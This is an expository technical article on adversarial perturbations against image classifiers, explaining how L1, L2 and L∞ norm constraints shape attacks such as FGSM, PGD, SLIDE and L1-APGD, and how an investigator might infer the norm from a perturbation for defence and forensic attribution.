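# Inferring an attacker's norm constraint from an adversarial perturbation

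## Norm-bounded attacks and the question of inferring the bound

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier err. Most research concerns images, where a person often cannot tell the altered picture from the original. Researchers usually limit the size of the change with a norm, which is a measure of a vector's length. The choice of norm affects whether an attacker changes every pixel faintly or a few pixels strongly. Norm identification is the reverse task of inferring which norm limited the attack from the perturbation or the altered image.

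In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each number in the image, the researchers worked out whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the classifier's loss (a score of how wrong its output is), and shifted it by 0.007 in that direction. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern of shifts resembles neither animal, and GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. A shift of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers.

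Such tiny shifts work because there are so many of them. A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m and an attacker moves each of the n coordinates by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. GoogLeNet takes in about 150,000 coordinates per image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

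### Norms, budgets and threat models

Let x be the clean input, δ the perturbation and x′ = x + δ the altered input. All three are vectors with n coordinates, one per pixel in a greyscale image and three per pixel in a colour image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the p-norm of a vector as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it gives the L2 norm, the Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest term dominates and the result is the L∞ norm, the largest single absolute change. For δ = (3, −4, 0, 0) the three norms are 7, 5 and 4. The literature also uses L0, the number of coordinates that change, which is 2 here. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of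 coordinates, so a colour pixel counts once however many of its channels change.

The budget, ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker allows, and the norm ball is the set of all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. In three dimensions, the L2 ball is round, the L∞ ball is a cube, and the L1 ball is an octahedron with its points on the axes. Budgets under different norms can't be compared as numbers. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) used budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 for L∞ attacks and from 0.25 to 2 for L2 attacks, on the same kind of images. The meaning of a budget also depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 means that each value can change by up to eight levels of an 8-bit image.

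A norm and a budget are part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker may do. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from full access to the model (white-box access) to seeing only the labels it returns. The norm and budget describe the attacker's capability. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) defines a threat model more formally, as a function from images to the set of altered images that the attacker may produce. It gives 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) as examples of typical L∞ budgets.

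Under this definition, a threat model restricts where x′ may lie but not how the attacker chooses among the permitted images. The restriction is also a convention, and an attacker outside the laboratory need not respect any norm. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ norm by arguing that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the sensor's precision. But Carlini and Wagner hold that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the norm-bounded threat model as a crude approximation of similarity.

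### Maximising loss and minimising distance

Attackers who do use a norm use it in one of two ways. A budget-bounded attack fixes ε in advance and searches the ball for the perturbation that does most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. The panda attack, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), approximates this with a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that raise the loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round:

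minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The earliest work on adversarial examples, by Szegedy and colleagues, took this second form with the L2 norm and a target label. Carlini and Wagner recount that the constrained problem was hard to solve directly, so Szegedy's group minimised a weighted sum, c · ‖x − x′‖₂² plus the loss for the target label, and searched for the value of c that gave the closest successful image. Carlini and Wagner's attack belongs to the same family, as does DeepFool, which moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary (the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes).

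A budget-bounded attacker gains nothing by stopping once the label has changed. If the loss keeps rising, the search ends on the surface of the ball, so ‖δ‖ₚ is close to ε across images. A minimum-norm attacker instead stops as soon as the classifier errs, so the size of δ depends on the image's distance from a decision boundary. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the resulting perturbation usually falls inside the budget an evaluator would have set. With such an attack, there may be no ε to recover, and the investigator can hope to learn only which norm the attacker minimised.

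Benchmark practice blurs the distinction between minimum-norm and budget-bounded attacks. To fit minimum-norm attacks into a strict threat model, *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* rejects any generated image that falls outside the permitted set. The remaining perturbations satisfy a bound that had no influence on their shape. Dong and colleagues use budget-bounded attacks but search for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeds, so the budget varies from image to image. "Which norm bounded this attack?" therefore has to mean which norm entered the optimisation, because a norm that was only checked afterwards may have had no effect on the perturbation.

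### Why a perturbation alone never proves its constraint

For any norm, a perturbation δ lies in every ball whose budget is at least the length of δ under that norm. This holds for L1, L2, L∞ and every p in between, so each δ lies in infinitely many norm balls.

Suppose an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 moves every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount. The image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates, so the perturbation has an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74, and an L1 norm of 8/255 × 3072, about 96.4. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2, or an L1 budget of 100, could have submitted the same vector. Measuring a perturbation therefore cannot confirm which constraint the attacker followed. It can only rule out constraints that the perturbation violates, as a change of 0.1 in one coordinate rules out an L∞ budget of 8/255.

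What makes inference possible is that attackers do not pick permitted vectors at random. An L2 attacker who wants as much loss as possible makes larger changes where the loss is more sensitive, and so would arrive at equal changes everywhere only if the sensitivity happened to be equal everywhere. For an L∞ attacker the equal pattern is the natural outcome. The reasoning has the form of Bayes' rule:

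P(p, ε | δ) ∝ P(δ | p, ε) × P(p, ε).

To specify P(δ | p, ε), the investigator needs a model of how the attacker optimises, including the loss, the algorithm and the number of steps. P(p, ε) requires a list of candidate norms and budgets and a judgement of how plausible each is. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓₚ attacks*, make both kinds of assumption explicit. They treat δ as a function of the attack type, the loss, the network and x, rather than as an arbitrary vector, and they consider three candidate norms, L1, L2 and L∞.

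Researchers should question the list of candidate norms more than they usually do, because some attackers use no norm bound. A patch attack, for instance, changes only one region of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount. A method that chooses among three norms will still assign such an image to one of them, unless its designer included an option to reject all three.

### Four levels of evidence

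An investigator is best placed when they have δ, the clean input x and the victim model. They can then compute the loss gradient g, the vector that shows how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of x changes, and compare δ with the perturbation that an attack under each candidate norm would produce from g. Exact formulas exist for a single step. They can also rerun whole attacks. An evaluator who generated the attacks is in this position, and so is a company that keeps the original files and runs its own classifier. Dong and colleagues describe transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on it to fool the real one as well. The comparison can mislead in these cases because the attacker followed the substitute's gradient, not the victim's.

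With only the perturbation δ, the investigator can see the size, sign and location of each change, but cannot check whether the large changes fall where the loss was most sensitive. An uneven δ might therefore reflect an L2 constraint acting on an ordinary gradient or some other constraint acting on an unusual one.

More often the investigator has only x′. Nicholson and Emanuele point out that a defender may lack the perturbation even when they know that someone has attacked the image. Thaker and colleagues state the difficulty more sharply: many pairs (x, δ) add up to the same x′, so the problem has no unique answer until someone adds assumptions about what clean images look like. One way forward is to build an estimate x̂ of the clean image and subtract it. The estimated perturbation is then

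x′ − x̂ = δ + (x − x̂),

which is the true perturbation plus everything that the reconstruction got wrong. Fine texture is hard to reconstruct, and an error of a few grey levels per pixel is as large as a typical δ. A reconstruction that looks excellent to the eye can therefore still swamp the evidence about the norm.

Several altered inputs from one attacker can reveal more about the norm constraint than a single image can. If the perturbations are available, the investigator can check whether their norms share an upper limit. A hundred perturbations whose L∞ norms all equal 8/255 are hard to explain as coincidence. The investigator should also check the other norms, because an attack that moves every coordinate by exactly ε has constant L1 and L2 norms too. In practice, the limits of the pixel range often make it possible to tell the norms apart. The attacker cannot push a pixel past black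 or white, so the L1 and L2 norms vary with the image while the L∞ norm stays at its limit. If only the altered images are available, pooling them still averages out some of the reconstruction error, but not the part that every reconstruction shares. Both approaches assume that the images come from the same attacker with the same settings, so they are unreliable if the attacker changes norm between images.

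### Detection, attribution and the uses of an answer

Detecting an attack means deciding whether an input is adversarial, and norm identification normally starts after that decision. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) likewise separates detection from the forensic diagnosis of an input already known to be adversarial. A norm classifier trained without clean images may well assign a norm to one, so its output is not evidence that an attack took place.

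Attack attribution means deciding which algorithm, settings or source model produced the altered input. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) and *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) study this problem. The norm can be one of the settings, but identifying the algorithm is not enough to identify the norm, because FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all come in L2 and L∞ versions. Nicholson and Emanuele raise the possibility that PGD and Square, which queries the model without access to its gradient, produce indistinguishable perturbations under the same L∞ bound. This would prevent attribution to one of the two algorithms, but it would not prevent identification of the norm.

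Defenders have the most direct use for the norm, because knowing it would let them choose the matching countermeasure. Tramer and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, observe that defences are typically tailored to one type of perturbation, offer no guarantee against others and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to them. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, classify perturbation types because single models trained against several types at once still lose robustness. The benefit of knowing the norm depends on how badly a mismatched defence performs, and Dong and colleagues found that the robustness of adversarially trained models (models trained on attacked inputs) can carry over to threat models outside their training. Evaluators who can identify norms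 can also check which attack types a set of attacked images covers. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) argues for testing against several types because real adversaries may use several, including unforeseen ones.

Forensic investigators want the norm as one clue among others. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme for this work. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) described two phases, the first to develop algorithms that identify the toolchain behind an attack and the second to develop scalable databases of toolchains. The programme covers falsified media as well as attacks on classifiers, and DARPA's *RED* justifies it on the grounds that recovering the tools and processes behind an attack may help identify the adversary. DARPA funded Nicholson and Emanuele's experiments, and Yao, Guo and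 colleagues have since written a monograph on the reverse engineering of deceptions. The norm by itself is weak evidence of a person's identity, because public software libraries offer attacks under several norms and anyone can change the setting.

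## The shape each norm gives to a perturbation

To recognise a norm from a perturbation, an investigator needs to know how each norm shapes perturbations. For a single small step, exact formulas describe this shape. Real attacks take many steps and must keep every pixel between black and white, so their perturbations follow these formulas only in part, with L1 attacks departing from them most.

### The best single step

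Write L(x) for the loss at x, with the model and the correct label fixed. Close to the clean input, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ,

where g is the loss gradient at x and g · δ is the inner product g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. An attacker who relies on this approximation maximises g · δ subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Each δᵢ should have the same sign as gᵢ, because the opposite sign would lower the loss. The attacker then has to decide how to divide the budget among the coordinates, and this is where the norm matters.

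Under the L1 norm, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget ε in every coordinate. A unit of change in coordinate i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker does best to put the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞. If two coordinates tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any split between them is equally good.

Under the L∞ norm, each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best choice is δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), the fast gradient sign method from the panda example. This raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

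In the L2 case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g · δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, a scaled copy of the gradient, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists all three steps as standard results.

### The power rule for p above 1

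The same reasoning gives a formula for every p above 1. Let tᵢ = |δᵢ|. The attacker maximises the sum of |gᵢ|tᵢ while the sum of tᵢᵖ stays at εᵖ. Raising tᵢ slightly adds |gᵢ| per unit to the loss and ptᵢ^(p−1) per unit to the constrained sum. At the best solution the ratio of these two rates is the same for every coordinate, since otherwise the attacker could gain by shifting budget from one coordinate to another. Hence tᵢ is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the result to use the whole budget gives

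δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ |gⱼ|^q)^(1/p), with q = p/(p−1),

and the loss rises by ε‖g‖_q.

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how strongly the perturbation favours large gradients. Suppose one coordinate has twice the gradient of another. The first then changes 2^(1/(p−1)) times as much as the second: 1.41 times at p = 3, 2 times at p = 2, 4 times at p = 1.5 and 1,024 times at p = 1.1. As p grows without limit, the exponent approaches 0 and the changes become equal, as in the L∞ formula. An investigator who knows the gradient g can use the exponent to test a suspected value of p.

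The best step leaves coordinates with a non-zero gradient unchanged only when p = 1. For any larger p, the penalty per unit of change, ptᵢ^(p−1), starts at zero, so a sufficiently small change is always worth making. When p = 1, this penalty is constant, and a coordinate with a smaller gradient never becomes worth changing.

A single step has the same proportions whether the attacker maximises loss within a norm budget or minimises the norm needed to cause an error, and only its size depends on that choice. If the loss must rise by m before the classifier errs, the smallest perturbation that achieves this under the linear approximation is the budget-bounded one with ε = m/‖g‖_q.

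### An example with eight coordinates

This example uses g = (4, −3, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Its largest entry is 4, its L2 norm is √30.55 ≈ 5.53 and its L1 norm is 11.3. The table gives the best step under each norm, in units of ε except in the last column. That column gives the step's effective sparsity, (L1 norm / L2 norm)², which equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed.

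| Norm limited | Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Loss gain | Effective sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| L2 | (0.72, −0.54, 0.36, 0.18, 0.09, −0.09, 0.04, 0.02) | 2.04 | 1 | 0.72 | 5.53 | 4.18 |
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | 11.3 | 8 |

The L∞ attack gains the most for a given ε because its budget permits a much longer vector. Per unit of L2 norm, the L2 attack gains 5.53 and the other two gain about 4 each. Per unit of L1 norm, the L1 attack gains 4, the L2 attack 2.70 and the L∞ attack 1.41.

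The L2 perturbation changes every coordinate, but the first three account for 95% of its squared length, so its effective sparsity is only 4.18. This value depends on g as well as on the norm. A gradient with eight equal entries would give an L2 perturbation with an effective sparsity of 8. For this g and intermediate norms, the power rule gives an effective sparsity of 1.11 at p = 1.1, 2.64 at p = 1.5 and 6.13 at p = 3.

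### Projected gradient descent

The linear approximation fails over larger distances, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. It starts from δ = 0 or from a random point in the norm ball and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the loss gradient at x + δ.
2. Add the best single step of size α under the chosen norm.
3. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point in the ball, measured by Euclidean distance.
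4. Return any pixel that has gone past black or white to the end of its range.

The third operation, projection, shapes the perturbation differently under each norm. Suppose a step has moved δ to v = (4, −3, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the same numbers as before but now representing a proposed perturbation in arbitrary units. With an L∞ budget of 1, the projection clips each entry to the range from −1 to 1 and gives (1, −1, 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), so large changes become equal in size and small ones stay the same. With an L2 budget of 2, the projection multiplies the whole vector by 2/5.53, which preserves its proportions.

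The L1 projection subtracts the same amount η from the size of every entry and sets any entry smaller than η to zero, an operation called soft thresholding. Shrinking any entry by one unit reduces the L1 norm by one unit, but the squared error grows faster the more an entry has already shrunk. Returning to the ball with the least squared error therefore means shrinking all entries equally, except those that reach zero first.

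To find η, the attacker sorts the sizes from largest to smallest, γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … ≥ γₙ, and computes

ηⱼ = (γ₁ + … + γⱼ − ε) / j

for each j. The right threshold is ηⱼ for the largest j at which γⱼ still exceeds ηⱼ. With a budget of 6 and the vector v, η₃ = (4 + 3 + 2 − 6)/3 = 1, which is below γ₃ = 2. The next value, η₄ = (10 − 6)/4, is also 1, and γ₄ = 1 does not exceed it, nor does any later entry exceed its own threshold. So η = 1 and the projected perturbation is (3, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with an L1 norm of exactly 6. Soft thresholding has removed five of the eight changes. An L1 attack can therefore end with few changed coordinates even if its steps touch many.

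Over a full run, the perturbation depends on all the gradients along the path. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues trained with an L∞ attack of 40 steps of 0.003 within a budget of 0.03, and an L2 attack of 50 steps of 0.05 within a budget of 0.5. The steps add up to four times the budget for L∞ and five times for L2, so the attack can reach the surface of the ball early and then move along it for the remaining steps.

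In the L∞ attack, a coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there. If the sign flips late in the run, the coordinate may finish anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03. The perturbation therefore has many changes of exactly ±ε and some smaller ones, whereas the one-step formula makes all changes the same size. If the run started at δ = 0, the smaller changes are whole multiples of 0.003, except where clipping to the valid pixel range altered them.

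An L2 attack that starts at zero produces a weighted sum of the gradients from its steps, each scaled to the same length. Every projection shrinks the sum so far, so later gradients count for more. The final δ may then point in a noticeably different direction from the gradient at the clean image, and an investigator who compares δ only with that gradient can miss an L2 attack.

In some models the gradient is a poor guide to perturbations that work. Tramer and Boneh found that the first layer of an MNIST classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks filtered out pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient with respect to them was zero and gave attackers no information about which ones to change under an L1 or L2 constraint. The classifier kept 66.9% accuracy against a gradient-based L1 attack but only 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, which does not use gradients.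 In the examples the researchers plotted, the successful perturbation was orthogonal to the one PGD had found. Comparing such a perturbation with g would reveal little about its norm.

### Why L1 attackers spread their steps

Plain PGD works badly under the L1 norm because the best step changes only one coordinate. On a CIFAR-10 image, 50 steps can change at most 50 of the 3,072 coordinates. The attack can also get stuck if the coordinate with the largest gradient is already at its maximum value and the gradient still points upward. Each step then pushes that coordinate past the limit and clips it back. Maini and colleagues avoid this loop by considering only coordinates that can still move.

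Tramer and Boneh designed Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE) to make faster progress. At each step the attacker:

1. computes g and discards the coordinates that cannot move any further in the direction of their gradient;
2. finds a chosen percentile of |g|, such as the 99th, and keeps the coordinates at or above it;
3. changes each of these k coordinates by α/k in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the step has an L1 norm of α;
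4. projects the total perturbation onto the L1 ball by soft thresholding.

On CIFAR-10, the 99th percentile leaves about 31 coordinates to change per step. To first order, each step raises the loss less than the steepest step, which changes only one coordinate. With the eight-coordinate gradient, dividing a step equally between the top two coordinates raises the loss by 3.5α, compared with 4α for the first coordinate alone. The attacker accepts the smaller increase to move many coordinates at once. In tests of up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, SLIDE with a suitable percentile reached a much higher loss than plain L1 PGD. It was also competitive with the slower elastic-net attack, which penalises a mixture of L1 and L2 norms.

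A SLIDE step is sparse, but like a small L∞ step, it changes each coordinate it touches by the same amount. It is the best single step for an attacker who has an L1 budget of α and may not change any coordinate by more than α/k. Such an attacker changes the coordinate with the largest gradient by the full α/k, then the one with the second largest, and so on until the budget runs out after k coordinates.

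The attacker chooses how many coordinates to change per step, and this choice can matter a great deal. When Tramer and Boneh used a fixed percentile in adversarial training, the model overfitted and did not become robust in general. They solved the problem by drawing the percentile at random between 80 and 99.5 for each attack, which on CIFAR-10 means about 614 to 15 coordinates per step. Maini and colleagues drew this number at random between 5 and 20. A norm identification tool could presumably also overfit to one level of sparsity if its designer trained it on a single L1 attack with default settings.

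### How the pixel range spreads an L1 perturbation

The one-step L1 formula usually can't be applied to an image. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an L1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. No coordinate can change by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least 12 coordinates to use the full budget. The pixel range has less effect on L2 and L∞ attacks because their usual budgets, 0.5 and 8/255, are smaller than the range.

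Croce and Hein derived the best single step when the pixel range is part of the constraint. The attacker ranks the coordinates by |gᵢ|, moves the first one to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, and continues down the ranking until the budget runs out. Suppose the first three coordinates in the eight-coordinate example have pixel values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the budget is 1. The first can rise by 0.3 and the second can fall by 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for the third. The perturbation is (0.3, −0.4, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the loss rises by 3 instead of 4.

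If pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed, a coordinate can move by 0.5 on average, so the attacker changes roughly two coordinates per unit of budget. For a budget of 12, Croce and Hein calculated an expected 24.67 changed coordinates. The figure will differ for real images. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so a pixel can move by its whole range or not at all, and a budget of 10 would allow about ten changes.

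The pixel range also complicates the projection. Earlier L1 attacks, including SLIDE, projected onto the L1 ball first and then clipped each pixel to its valid range, as in the last two operations of the PGD list. This can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose the budget is 1, the proposed perturbation is (1.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the first pixel can increase by only 0.3, while the others have plenty of room. Soft thresholding gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), and clipping the first pixel leaves (0.3, 0.2, 0), which uses half the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (0.3, 0.55, 0.15), which uses the whole budget and changes one more coordinate.

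Croce and Hein showed that the two-stage method never gives a perturbation with a larger L1 norm than the exact projection. In their simulations, its perturbations landed far inside the L1 ball when a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, a range that includes SLIDE's default of 31. The L1 norms of a set of perturbations may therefore all fall well short of the budget, even though the attacker was trying to maximise loss, and an investigator who estimated the budget from the largest of them would get too low a figure.

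L1-APGD uses the exact projection and adjusts the sparsity of its steps. It first changes a fifth of all coordinates at each step, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular checkpoints, it resets this number to two-thirds of the number of coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far. By the end, the average step changes about 2ε coordinates, in line with the theory. The strongest version first searches balls of three times and twice the budget, then projects the result onto the ball set by the actual budget. With 100 iterations and a budget of 12, it reduced the accuracy of one L2-robust CIFAR-10 model to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. On 11 of 12 models, it was the strongest of the eight attacks compared.

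### L1 and sparse attacks in current use

L1-APGD and SLIDE remain common reference attacks. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses both as established L1 methods, along with FMN-L1, a fast minimum-norm attack. Its benchmark for strength is L1-AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of L1-APGD, a minimum-norm attack and a version of Square. With a budget of 4, the ensemble succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that an undefended model had classified correctly, compared with 96.2% for L1-APGD alone and 95.7% for FMN-L1. An evaluator who wants typical L1 perturbations can therefore use L1-APGD without losing much strength.

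Other recent sparse attacks limit L0, the number of changed coordinates. σ-zero, published in 2025 and cited in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), uses gradients to optimise the L0 norm. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces ATOS, which replaces L0 with a smooth approximation and can select single coordinates, whole pixels or groups of pixels. An L0 limit restricts how many coordinates change but not by how much, so sparsity alone is not enough to identify an L1 constraint.

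The perturbations from L1-APGD are sparse, though less so than the one-step theory predicts. Shirian and colleagues report a median effective sparsity of 37 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of up to 4, and of 215 on ImageNet with budgets of up to 20. With uniformly distributed pixel values, the best single step would change about 9 coordinates on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. Effective sparsity cannot exceed the number of changed coordinates, so the L1-APGD perturbations changed at least four times as many. They were still concentrated on about 1% of the coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image and well under 1% in an ImageNet image, with median peak changes of 0.31 and 0.46.

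Attackers could spread these perturbations over many more coordinates with only a small drop in success rate. Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 budget fixed, capped the change in each coordinate, and enforced both limits at every step. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier), a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate of L1-APGD from 96.0% to 92.7%, and the median effective sparsity rose to 90. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate from 89.0% to 85.0%, and the effective sparsity reached about 1,770. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended model, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their original success rate.

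A few large changes are thus more a tendency of L1 optimisers than a requirement for fooling an undefended model. The cap is itself an L∞ limit, so an investigator who named only one norm would give an incomplete answer. The attacker does have to apply the cap during the optimisation. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN-L1 without a cap and cut the large changes down afterwards, its success rate was 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when the cap applied throughout. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, which probably explains why removing part of the perturbation undid almost every success.

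Adversarially trained models gave less consistent results. On two models trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, none of the caps tested preserved 95% of L1-APGD's success, but SLIDE kept that share of its success with a cap of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 model and 4/255 on the ImageNet model. How concentrated an L1 perturbation has to be therefore depends on the victim model and the algorithm as well as the norm.

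## Why L1 and L2 perturbations can look alike

L1 and L2 perturbations can look the same to a person, satisfy each other's budgets, or produce measurements with distributions so similar that no test can separate them. Each of these happens only under particular budgets, gradients or algorithms, and only the last makes it impossible to identify the norm. With the concentrated L1 attacks in common use, the L2 perturbation is often closer in direction to the L∞ perturbation than to the L1 one.

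### Budgets and effective sparsity

Effective sparsity, (L1 norm / L2 norm)², stays the same when an attacker enlarges or shrinks every change in proportion, so it is a property of the perturbation's direction. Along a direction with effective sparsity s, the L1 norm is always √s times the L2 norm. Suppose an attacker scales the direction until its L1 norm equals the L1 budget, ε₁. Its L2 norm is then ε₁/√s, which is within the L2 budget, ε₂, exactly when

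s ≥ (ε₁/ε₂)².

Scaling the same direction to the full L2 budget gives an L1 norm of ε₂√s, which is within the L1 budget if and only if s is at or below the same threshold. As a perturbation is scaled up, it therefore reaches the L2 limit first if it is concentrated (s below the threshold), the L1 limit first if it is widely spread (s above the threshold), and both at once if s equals the threshold.

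For MNIST, Maini and colleagues used budgets of 10 for L1, 2 for L2 and 0.3 for L∞, so the threshold is (10/2)² = 25. An attacker who changes 25 of the image's 784 pixels by 0.4 uses up both the L1 and L2 budgets. A change of 0.4 exceeds the L∞ budget, but 33 changes of 0.3 satisfy all three. A full L∞ perturbation, which changes every pixel by 0.3, has an L2 norm of 8.4 and an L1 norm of about 235, more than 4 times and 23 times the respective budgets. Real L∞ attacks on MNIST have smaller norms because a black pixel cannot become darker. Even if the pixel range blocked half the changes, the L2 and L1 norms would still be 5.9 and 118.

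Their CIFAR-10 budgets are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L∞, which give a threshold of (12/0.5)² = 576 coordinates. An attacker who changes 576 of the 3,072 coordinates by 0.0208 each uses up the L1 and L2 budgets and stays within the L∞ budget. A full L∞ perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.66 and an L1 norm of 92, so it is again well outside the L1 and L2 balls.

The threshold is about 3% of all coordinates for MNIST and 19% for CIFAR-10. It can be small for larger images too. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked ImageNet classifiers with budgets that doubled from one test to the next, starting at 9,562.5 for L1 and 150 for L2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Each L1 budget is 63.75 times the L2 budget at the same place in the series, so the threshold is 63.75², or about 4,064 of 150,528 coordinates (2.7%).

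An L1 attack can fall on either side of such a threshold, depending on its algorithm. Kang and colleagues used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which avoids projection. Each step finds the best perturbation for the current gradient within the L1 budget and the pixel range, then averages it with those from earlier steps. With the smallest budget, a step moves about 75 coordinates if the average move is half the pixel range. Fifty steps with no coordinates in common would change 3,750 coordinates, just below the threshold. If both budgets were doubled, the threshold would stay the same, but the attack could change up to 7,500 coordinates. Steps usually overlap, so the real numbers will be lower, but averaging still makes the attack's perturbation more spread out than any single step's.

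### How closely the directions agree

Budgets limit a perturbation's length, but an investigator can also compare the directions of two perturbations. The usual measure is the cosine, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their L2 norms. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 indicates a strong relationship.

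A one-step L2 attack follows the gradient g. As a simple model of an L1 attack, suppose the attacker picks the k coordinates with the largest gradients and changes each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in a step of SLIDE. If k covers all n coordinates, this is the one-step L∞ attack. The cosine with the L2 attack is

(sum of the k largest |gᵢ|) / (√k ‖g‖₂).

How closely the L1 and L2 perturbations align depends on how the gradient's entries vary in size. If the entries are independent and n is large, the cosine between the two perturbations can be calculated exactly for Gaussian and Laplace gradients. A Laplace gradient has more very large entries and more entries close to zero than a Gaussian gradient with the same variance. If the L1 attacker changes a fraction q = k/n of the coordinates, the cosine is 2φ(t)/√q for a Gaussian gradient, where φ is the standard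 Gaussian density and t is chosen so that a fraction q of standard Gaussian values exceed it in absolute value. For a Laplace gradient, the cosine is √q(1 + ln(1/q))/√2. The cosine between the L1 and L∞ perturbations is √q for any distribution, because the two have the same sign wherever both make a change.

| Coordinates changed | Cosine with L2 attack, Gaussian gradient | Cosine with L2 attack, Laplace gradient | Cosine with L∞ attack |
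|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 100% (the L∞ attack) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1 |

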